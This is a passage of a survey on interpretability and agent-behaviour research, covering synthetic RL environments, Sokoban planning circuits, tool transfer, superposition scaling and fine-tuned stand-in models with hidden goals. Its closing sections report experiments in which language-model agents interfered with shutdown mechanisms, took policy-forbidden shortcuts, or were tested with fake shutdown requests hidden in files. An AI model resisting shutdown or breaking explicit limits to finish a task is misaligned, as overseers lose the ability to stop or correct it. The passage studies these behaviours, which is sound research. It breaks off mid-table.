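A researcher can also have an optimiser design the smaller environment in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a new agent in a synthetic environment, usually a neural network that generates states and rewards. The outer loop tests the agent in the original environment and adjusts the network so that later agents score higher there. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) describes synthetic versions of two simple control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, and compares the states and rewards that agents encounter in the synthetic and real versions.

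Liesen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Minimal Reinforcement Learning Environments*, let the optimiser choose the starting states as well. In most of their tasks, more than 80% of the synthetic episodes then ended after one step. They then fixed the length at one step, which turns the environment into a contextual bandit, where the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward, and the episode ends. The network that generates this environment has a single hidden layer of 32 units.

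Agents trained in these environments for 10,000 steps could control simulated robots that have to hop, walk or swim. The table compares their scores with those of agents trained with the learning algorithms PPO and TD3 for about five million steps in the original environments.

| Task | PPO, original | PPO, one-step | TD3, original | TD3, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,522 | 854 | 3,326 | 2,985 |
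| Walker2d | 2,040 | 858 | 4,606 | 1,322 |
| Swimmer | 84 | 349 | 232 | 365 |
| Halfcheetah | 3,487 | 1,657 | 13,214 | 6,556 |

The one-step agents did better at swimming and nearly as well at hopping with TD3, but much worse at walking. It is still remarkable that an agent can learn to walk in an environment where actions have no later consequences.

Liesen and colleagues prove that a suitable one-step environment exists for every MDP. The proof simply sets the reward for each action to its optimal value in the original environment:

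R′(s, a) = Q*(s, a)

If the delivery robot's choice of route is a single action, the one-step environment would give a reward of 0.723 for the short route and 0.778 for the long one, and a new robot would learn to take the long one. But the forklifts, the distances and the discount factor would be represented only by those two numbers, so someone who asks why the robot takes the long route would learn only that its reward is higher. Rewards of 0 and 1 would work equally well, because only the ranking of the actions matters.

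The optimiser doesn't have to use this construction, and it found something better for balancing a pendulum. Agents learned poorly when Liesen and colleagues replaced the learned reward with an expert's action values. They also learned poorly within 10,000 steps when their starting states came from an expert's runs, perhaps because the learned starting states covered much more of the possible range. So some features of a learned environment are there because they speed up learning, and may have no counterpart in the original task.

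### Why an equal score is not an explanation

Some researchers have gone further and removed the environment. Lupu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour Distillation*, evolved small sets of examples, each pairing a state with the right action, and trained new agents to copy them. Two examples were enough for CartPole, and four could train competitive agents on some robot-control tasks. Wilhelm and Ventura (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets*, reduced the Atari game Centipede to ten examples. After one update on these examples, new agents averaged 8,042 points, compared with 8,011 for agents trained on the game itself.

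The number of examples doesn't measure how simple Centipede is to play. Each example carries a score for every action, and Wilhelm and Ventura confirm an earlier result that the smallest workable set for c equally necessary actions has ⌈c/2⌉ + 1 examples. A two-dimensional version of CartPole with four actions therefore needs three examples. Agents averaged a reward of 365 with three examples and 41 with two. Because the minimum depends on how many actions the agent has to tell apart, a hard game with few actions could need fewer examples than an easy game with many.

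How well the examples work also depends on the networks that learn from them. When Wilhelm and Ventura changed only the scale of the networks' random starting weights, the average reward from training on the three examples fell from 365 to 16. The examples don't have to resemble anything that can happen in the original environment, and they contain no information about how that environment responds to actions. Lupu and colleagues likewise describe their sets as summaries of an expert policy, not of the environment.

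Agents with high scores may not behave as their designers intended. In a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up, Lupu and colleagues' method found a fault in the collision physics that launched the humanoid into the air. This behavior scored extremely well, so someone comparing only scores would count it as a success.

CartPole also shows how small versions of the same task can suggest different accounts of it. Lupu and colleagues' two examples, like those of Wilhelm and Ventura, train the agent to move in the direction the pole is leaning. In Liesen and colleagues' one-step environment, changing the pole's angle hardly affects the reward, while changing the velocities affects it more. Both the examples and the environment can train an agent to balance the pole, so neither shows which cue an existing agent uses. Finding that out requires testing a fixed agent while varying the angle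 and the velocities separately.

Lupu and colleagues sensibly suggest using their examples as a starting point for hypotheses. But these methods select for high scores, and an agent that runs to the right scores as well on ordinary CoinRun levels as one that heads for the coin. To explain the agent that runs to the right, a small environment has to produce new agents that make the same mistake when the coin is moved.

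### Several changes can remove the same behaviour

Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that any policy can match any other if translations of states and actions are unrestricted, so they allow only meaningful transforms in the list. But even a list of meaningful transforms can produce more than one explanation. If the taxi in the worked example starts with 10 units of fuel instead of 8, it still can't complete the 12-step direct trip. Removing the fuel limit ends the detour as before, but now removing the walls does too, because it shortens the direct trip to exactly 10 steps.

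The delivery robot's detour has at least three such explanations. The short route becomes the better one if the chance of a trap falls below about 14%, if the long route grows from 25 steps to 33, or if the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.98. Choosing the smallest change doesn't determine which explanation is best, because the size of a change depends on how one describes the warehouse. Lengthening the route, for example, could mean changing one number or adding eight squares. The best explanation depends on what the observer didn't know. A search that stops at the first change that works doesn't show the alternatives, so it would be better to report every small change that works.

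### Chance, and a different agent

Training also depends on chance, through the network's starting weights and the actions the agent happens to try. Wilhelm and Ventura trained five PPO agents in the same way to control a simulated robot called Half Cheetah. The agents' scores averaged 1,908, with a standard deviation of 1,347. The difference between two such agents' scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1,347, or about 1,900, which is about the same as the average score. A researcher who trained one agent with a feature and one without it could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the feature.

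Searching through many transforms makes it more likely that an irrelevant one will produce the expected policy by luck. If each of 20 irrelevant transforms has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher should therefore train several new agents with any transform the search finds, and the same number in the unchanged environment. If four out of ten robots from the unchanged simulation take the short route, chance is part of the reason this robot takes the long one.

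The faster searches start from the old policy, which saves time but tests something different from training from scratch. If the delivery robot continues training after the forklifts have gone, it may keep turning away at the stripe and never discover that the loading bay is safe. A robot trained from scratch has no such habit and is more likely to find the short route. Continued training shows whether the existing robot would unlearn the detour, while training from scratch shows whether a robot would learn the detour without forklifts.

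Even a well-run retraining test uses new agents, which may behave like the original for a different reason. Suppose ten new robots trained in the unchanged simulation all take the long route. In the second warehouse, only six of them turn away from yellow stripes, while the other four recognise the loading bay by its doors. The forklifts may explain why all ten learned the detour, but not why the original robot learned to rely on the stripe.

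## Taking a small agent apart and testing whether the finding transfers

Retraining tests show what agents tend to learn in a given environment, but not how a particular network turns observations into actions. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study this by examining the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an observation.

It is hard to know what to look for inside an agent, because even a small network produces thousands of activations at each step, and most have no obvious meaning. In a small environment, a researcher can write down the right plan, or record what the agent goes on to do, and look for an internal signal that matches it. Nobody can do this for an agent that handles a company's email, because there are too many reasonable ways to do that job to list them all.

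The puzzle game Sokoban suits this approach well. The player moves around an 8 × 8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A complete plan for the boxes is also easy to draw, with an arrow on every square that a box will leave.

Much of the work on Sokoban uses a network design from 2019 called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its three layers each store 32 numbers for every square, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Training is model-free, meaning the network gets rewards but no description of the rules and no search procedure. DRC agents nevertheless solve more levels if they have to wait before moving. This suggests they use the time to plan, but they could also have learned many rules of thumb that happen to work better with extra computation.

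In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to settle which it is. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

### Reading the plan

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. For every square, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer is one of the four directions or "never". The board doesn't show these answers because they depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers took them from recordings of whole episodes.

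For each value k, the probe computes a score

l_k = w_k · g

where g holds the 32 activations at a square and w_k holds 32 learned weights. The value with the highest score is the prediction. Such a probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. As a control, the researchers trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did much worse. Letting a probe see the neighbouring squares as well helped a lot when it read the board, but hardly at all when it read the activations. The agent therefore seems to store what it has worked out about each square at that square.

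Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows. The arrows usually trace connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes one is missing. In the second step of the study, Bush and colleagues followed these maps from tick to tick. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that turned out to be impossible, then changed to a longer one. In another, the pairing of boxes with targets changed.

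These examples were selected, but the study also measured 1,000 episodes in which the researchers held the agent still for its first five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks. This shows that the internal plan moved closer to what the agent later did, which doesn't necessarily mean the plan got better.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plan, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when it had to wait five steps. The two measures rose together, so the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could read its plans. But many things improve together during training, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the plan directly.

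### Changing the plan

A probe can succeed by reading information that the network never uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task the models were trained on. Researchers therefore follow a probe with an intervention, a change to the activations or weights of a running network, and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. Unlike a fixed-agent test, an intervention leaves the game unchanged.

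For the third step, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. To redirect it, they used the probe's own weights, adding the vector for "never" to the activations on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

g′ = g + w_k

The intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The test used 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box did. The table compares the success rates with those for random vectors of similar size.

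| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent. The fair measure is therefore the difference between the columns, which for boxes ranges from 25 percentage points in the first layer to 76 in the third. Even the smallest difference suggests that the agent uses these signals to choose its route.

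An intervention can still leave it unclear what a component does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch from singing, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird soon sings again. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that receive signals from it. Similarly, redirecting the Sokoban agent shows that its stored arrows matter, but not how the network computes them.

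### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for that computation in the weights of another DRC agent. Its three layers have 96 channels in all, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They inspected every channel and found 59 "path channels", which store future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others later ones, so the network can plan two different pushes from the same square at different times.

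To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly selected path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

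The network computes new activations with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies in the same way at every square and its neighbours. With the channels labelled, the researchers could read what many of the kernels do:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen each piece one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Those for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
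3. Obstacles produce negative values. The plan-extension kernels carry these back along the path, which erases its last stretch and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The agent favours whichever path connects first, rather than comparing the lengths of paths. In normal play the first path to connect is usually the shortest, because paths grow at a limited speed. An observer might therefore conclude that the agent compares lengths, especially since it loses 0.1 points per step in training. To test whether it does, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and wrote both into the starting activations with the last two squares of each missing. The network chose the longer route, whose signal arrived stronger. When the longer route lacked three squares and the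 shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

The path channels also gave better control of the agent than probes did. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

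Parts of the network remain unexplained. Twenty-one channels have no label, and the account doesn't cover how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle slightly can also change which plan the agent chooses, for no apparent reason.

### A board sixteen times as large

The agent was trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares, counting the outer wall. Its kernels work on a board of any size, but the part that chooses the action does not, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a probe that chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time. The agent then solved one winding level at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40.

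The path channels showed why. A path faded after 10 to 15 squares and never reached the other end. If each square passed on 90% of its activation, for instance, 35% would be left after 10 squares and about 1.5% after 40. This suggests strengthening the kernels that keep a path going. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's stored state by 1.2, the agent solved the 40 × 40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows a run at 1.4 stuck in a loop.

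It is a good test because the explanation came first and led to a repair that worked far outside the training range. However, the explanation seems to imply that only the kernels of the path channels should be strengthened, and doing that worked less well than strengthening a broader set.

### Whether other agents plan in the same way

The evidence that this kind of agent plans in Sokoban is strong. Taufeeque and colleagues also describe their network as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. A single example, even a small agent, is enough to show that such systems exist.

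The claim that other agents plan in the same way needs evidence from those agents. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more DRC networks with different random starting weights. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. One reason for doubt is that DRC's grid of locally connected units fits Sokoban's board almost perfectly. A language model that reads an inbox has no such grid on which to build paths, so the Sokoban agent shows only one way planning could happen in such a model.

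The phrase "in the same way" also needs a definition. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which a mechanism might carry over from one model to another:

- Function: some component does the same job in both models, wherever it is.
- Position: the component sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
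- Development: it appears at a similar point in training.
- Relation: it connects to other components in a similar way.
- Configuration: it corresponds to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

The kernels extend paths in all five Sokoban networks, and competing directions generally suppress each other.

Trott tested position and development on attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A "1-back" head draws mainly on the token immediately before. If A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j in a text of n tokens, a head's score is

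R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + ⋯ + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Trott computed this for four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each. In all four sizes, 1-back heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest scores. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes. A head's position in one model is therefore little help in finding its counterpart in another, and the training step at which it appeared is more useful. Trott adds that an attention pattern alone doesn't prove what a head is for.

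### Matching mechanisms and moving tools

Comparing the mechanisms of two networks normally requires an explanation of both. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether the mechanisms match without explaining either network. They make variants of each network by changing only components that play no part in the behaviour, so each variant should work the same way as its original. They then measure how often a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks work alike, this should happen about half the time.

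Each round makes this comparison once for each network. If s is the number of times that a network is closer to its own variant over n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if ten of them favour the network's own variant and 0 if all 20 do. Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Scores averaged 0.43 among four algorithms that sort the list, but 0.01 between those four and two that count instead.

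Sun and Toneva then tested language models on completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" with the right name. Pythia-160M matched Pythia-2.8B, which is about 17 times as large, so an explanation of the small model should also cover the large one on this task. Pythia models mostly did not match models from another family, GPT-2. Pairs across the two families scored 0.13 on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. Two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't say why. Their method also requires knowing which components take part in the behaviour. Earlier researchers had already worked this out for this task by taking the models apart.

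Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether a tool built in one model could be used in another. One tool is a "correctness direction". To compute it, they take the activations for the right answer to a question, subtract the average for the wrong answers, and average the differences over 50 questions. They then score each new answer by how far its activations lie along this direction. To transfer the direction to a second model, they run both models on the same unlabelled text and fit a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's.

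Armstrong and colleagues did this for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of the benefit that survived:

recovery = (carried − baseline) / (own − baseline)

For example, if a model picks the right answer 50% of the time without help, 70% with its own direction and 60% with one carried over, recovery is half. The table shows recovery on two sets of questions and the accuracy of a second tool that tells positive reviews from negative ones. The models' own review tools averaged 89.5% accuracy.

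| Text used to fit the map | ARC (science questions) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Review accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions plus text from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The general text already included 600 ARC questions, but without answers, and the correctness direction reads a question followed by an answer. The map had therefore never covered the activations that the tool depends on. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score c between 0 and 1 and prove that, if the two models correspond linearly, the angle θ between the carried direction and the model's own satisfies

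sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For ARC, adding text from the task raised c from 0.58 to 0.83. Even with κ = 1, this lowers the largest possible angle only from about 55° to 34°, so the bound is loose, but coverage did predict recovery fairly well across thousands of runs.

These results are encouraging for simple tools. But a direction is much simpler than the Sokoban planner, with its many channels and kernels, and Armstrong and colleagues did not try to transfer circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation together.

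### A toy model that predicts a number

Researchers can also test a toy model on real systems if it predicts a quantity they can measure in both. The best example concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their representations overlap. Researchers at Anthropic built a toy model of this in 2022, using the tiny networks mentioned at the start. Liu, Liu and Gore adapted it in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) to study why larger language models make smaller errors.

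The network receives n features x, compresses them into m numbers h, and tries to restore the original as y:

h = Wᵀx  
y = ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss is the average of ‖y − x‖². Each row of the weight matrix W is a vector that represents one feature. If two vectors overlap, one feature causes errors in the other, and some overlap is unavoidable when n is larger than m. Among ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

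√[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

Three vectors in a plane, for instance, overlap least when they point 120° apart, and the overlap is then 0.5 in size. When ν is much larger than m, the bound approaches √(1/m). The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it should shrink as 1/m, and doubling the network's width should halve the loss.

This holds only if the network represents nearly all the features. A network could instead represent the most common ones perfectly and drop the rest. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the loss then shrinks as 1/m^(α−1). For language tokens, α is close to 1, so such a model would hardly improve as it grew wider. The exponent would therefore be about 1 in the first case and about 0 in the second.

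Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, after subtracting the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size. From published results for a fifth family, Chinchilla, they calculated 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width leaves 53% of the size-dependent loss instead of the predicted 50%. The match is close for such a simple model, but the predicted exponent of 1 lies outside both error ranges.

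An exponent near 1 doesn't prove that superposition is the cause. Another toy model predicts the same value because many noisy parameters do the same job and their errors average out, though that model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Liu and colleagues also measured the overlaps between the vectors that language models use for tokens, and found that the squared overlaps shrink roughly as 1/m. This measurement is better evidence because it tests the proposed mechanism as well as its result.

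The toy model leaves out the layers that process text, which also contribute to the loss. Liu and colleagues suspect that this contribution has shrunk at a similar rate because designers increase width and depth together. Above 70 billion parameters, designers have mostly added depth, so Liu and colleagues expect the prediction to become less useful at that size.

### Stand-ins that show how they were made

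The Sokoban agents learned to plan because planning earned reward, not because anyone set out to teach them to plan. This makes them more convincing examples than an agent built to show the behaviour under study. With language models, researchers often have to build in the behaviour. They fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on a narrow set of examples until it has, say, a hidden goal, then use it as a stand-in for a model that might acquire such a goal by accident.

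*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason for caution. It reports that researchers can read the effects of narrow training by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on thousands of documents so that it secretly favours one supplier, then uses that model to test a tool for finding hidden goals. If the tool reports something about the supplier, it may have detected the goal or only a trace of the documents. A model that picked up the same preference during ordinary training, among millions of unrelated examples, might carry no such trace, and the tool could miss the preference.

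A useful control would be a second model fine-tuned on the same number of documents about the supplier, but ones that don't teach the preference. If the tool flags both models, it is detecting the topic. The team could also mix the special documents with increasing amounts of ordinary text and see at what point the tool stops working.

### The dispute over proxy tasks

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether small or artificial systems are worth studying. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now judges its progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems chosen so that solving them would be evidence of progress on a larger safety goal. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have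 trained into a model. The team is wary of toy models and very small language models because researchers can easily spend months on quirks that larger models don't share.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly propose judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside its own field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that the field already has such results, citing the discovery of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. That discovery helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to the usual architecture of language models.

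Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. Gao also sees measurable progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, while newer work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. However, the newer work uses models trained from scratch to be easy to interpret, so these models are also stand-ins until someone extends the method to existing ones.

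The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the pragmatic approach combines two kinds of success, improving a score and discovering how the model works, though either can happen without the other. yogesh expects the work on understanding to disappear if researchers have to beat simpler methods that ignore a model's internals. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both camps, argues that each is right about something important but misses something else.

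The 40 × 40 Sokoban level suggests that the conflict is less sharp than yogesh fears. Solving it was a measurable task, and the researchers succeeded because they understood how the network builds paths. Still, a better Sokoban player is of little use, and DeepMind's team could fairly ask what the result shows about language models.

One reader of Gao's essay proposes starting again with one-layer models and moving to two layers, then four, only after fully understanding the smaller ones. Each move to a larger model would test whether the previous explanation transferred. This approach would be slow, and a four-layer network is still very far from the agents people now use.

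## Varying a test scenario for a language-model agent

Researchers can't yet analyse a large language-model agent as thoroughly as they analysed the Sokoban network. To find out why such an agent misbehaves, they more often write a small scenario in which it does so, edit the scenario, and check whether the misbehaviour stops. These edits are fixed-agent tests on text, which can be interpreted in several ways. An agent that ignores an invented email from its manager may have misread the email, given more weight to another instruction, or doubted that the manager wrote it. An edit is useful when the agent would respond to it differently depending on which explanation is true.

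### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language-model agents simple maths problems to solve on a computer, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, the agent received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. Palisade counted an agent as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the problems. In the first round of experiments, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs.

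*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the experiment to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises the main rates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the message added that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

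The position of the instruction mattered too. Besides the user's message, a model receives a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the application's developer. OpenAI trains its models to give these more weight than a user's requests. Yet Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Models resisted up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

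### Google DeepMind's edits

These rates are consistent with an agent that tries to keep itself running, but also with one that only tries to finish its maths problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built its own version of the scenario to find out which explanation was better. The team counted a run as compliant only if the agent's next action was to request the next problem, which let the shutdown happen. A run in which the agent first tried to submit its answers early counted as non-compliant. This measure is stricter than Palisade's, so the two groups' rates aren't directly comparable. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro over 1,000 runs of each version.

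| Version of the scenario | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team also ran the last three versions 500 times each with o3 and o4-mini, and both models always complied. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and with none in 500, about 0.6%.

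The last version removes the conflict between the task and the shutdown. An agent that valued staying on for its own sake would have about as much reason to resist after finishing the maths as before. The models' written reasoning also suggests that they resisted in order to finish the task. When Gemini had advance instructions to allow shutdown and still didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

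The effect of the edit about priority is harder to isolate because the edit changed two things. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, so the new wording also told it to keep asking for problems. That addition may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

The same detail helps explain why the two groups' results differ under explicit instructions. Palisade still saw some resistance with its firmest wording, while DeepMind's team saw none with its own. Palisade's wording also worked less well than DeepMind's when the team tried it in its environment. The choice of models may matter too, since DeepMind's team didn't test Grok 4.

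### Unclear instructions or a drive to finish

DeepMind's team concluded that the original scenario gave the models two conflicting orders and no way to rank them. On this reading, the danger is that an agent does harm that neither it nor its user intended. The team didn't rule out that the models mildly prefer to stay on, but thought the scenario too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

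One of Palisade's researchers replied that the two groups mostly agree. Palisade had never claimed that the models had a general will to survive, and its researchers also think that something like a drive to complete tasks causes much of the resistance. The researcher added that a priority instruction hadn't stopped every model in Palisade's tests, and that there are so many possible prompts that someone can always find one that removes a particular behaviour.

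Other readers of the DeepMind result think a drive to finish tasks is dangerous in itself. They base this on instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. If an agent concludes during each job that shutdown would stop it from finishing, it will resist shutdown each time, even without a lasting wish to survive. Adding a sentence about shutdown to the instructions fixes only that step, and a developer can't write a sentence for every harmful step that might help with some task. Defenders of DeepMind's reading answer that if an agent takes its goals from its instructions, people can put limits there too. They worry more about an agent that has its own goal and carries it from one job to the next.

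Both sides expect the priority sentence to work, so its success doesn't favor either one. A better test would use a general instruction that never mentions shutdown, such as "follow the user's intentions". If the agent still resisted shutdown, that would suggest that people have to forbid each harmful step separately. Even then, a defender could say that the agent couldn't have known what the user wanted in such an odd situation.

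The effect of threatening the agent also depends on its instructions. Palisade found that resistance rose in every model it tested when the prompt warned that this was the model's only copy and that it would never run again. In DeepMind's version, where the instructions explicitly gave shutdown priority, the threat of replacement had no visible effect. A threat may therefore matter only when the instructions leave the agent some choice.

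Thorstad doubts that Palisade's results say much about catastrophic risk, because the task involved no serious harm, the study tested only one task, the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and DeepMind's clearer instructions removed it. The point about Grok 4 fits the results better when the instructions were in the user's message than when they were in the system prompt, where models in general obeyed less. The success of clearer instructions is reassuring only for conflicts that someone has foreseen. The objection about a single task was fair, but other groups have since tested similar conflicts in many more tasks.

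### Making the shortcut more or less useful

If a drive to finish tasks explains this kind of behaviour, agents should break rules more often when that is the only way to finish. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with seven invented office jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an official route and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. There were eight variants of every job, and ten models ran each variant three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The table shows how often agents took the shortcut in seven of the variants, out of 210 runs each.

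| Variant | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Vague policy | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Success described as critical | 4 |
| Success described as critical, with the agent's existence at stake | 3 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%, while dramatic language about the stakes had no clear effect. Agents also ignored a permitted shortcut when it didn't help. These results fit a drive to finish the task much better than a drive to survive.

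Unclear instructions are also a weaker explanation here than in the maths scenario, because the policy in the blocked variant plainly forbade the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all the agents that took shortcuts and confirmed 83 cases. In 69 of those, the agent had opened the relevant policy or a document that stated the limit before acting. Still, in a follow-up with the two Gemini models that had produced two thirds of all the cases, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts in blocked jobs from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

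Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in any variant, so not all current models have this tendency. The blocked variant also requires that the agent be able to get around the block, which depends on how each job's tools work. The effect could be larger or smaller in other jobs.

### Whether the agent believes the request

An agent may also keep working because it doubts that a shutdown request is genuine. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or a file, and developers train agents to ignore such instructions. A refusal might then be a sign of good security.

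In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to shutdown requests. They gave agents a tool that checks whether a request carries a trusted operator's digital signature. They then took recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request in one of six wordings at one of ten points, and asked a model to continue. With seven models and 150 recordings, this came to 63,000 tests. Agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

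They also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and a third test in which a file or database result contained a fake shutdown request that the agent should have ignored. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't stop, with check | Didn't stop, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
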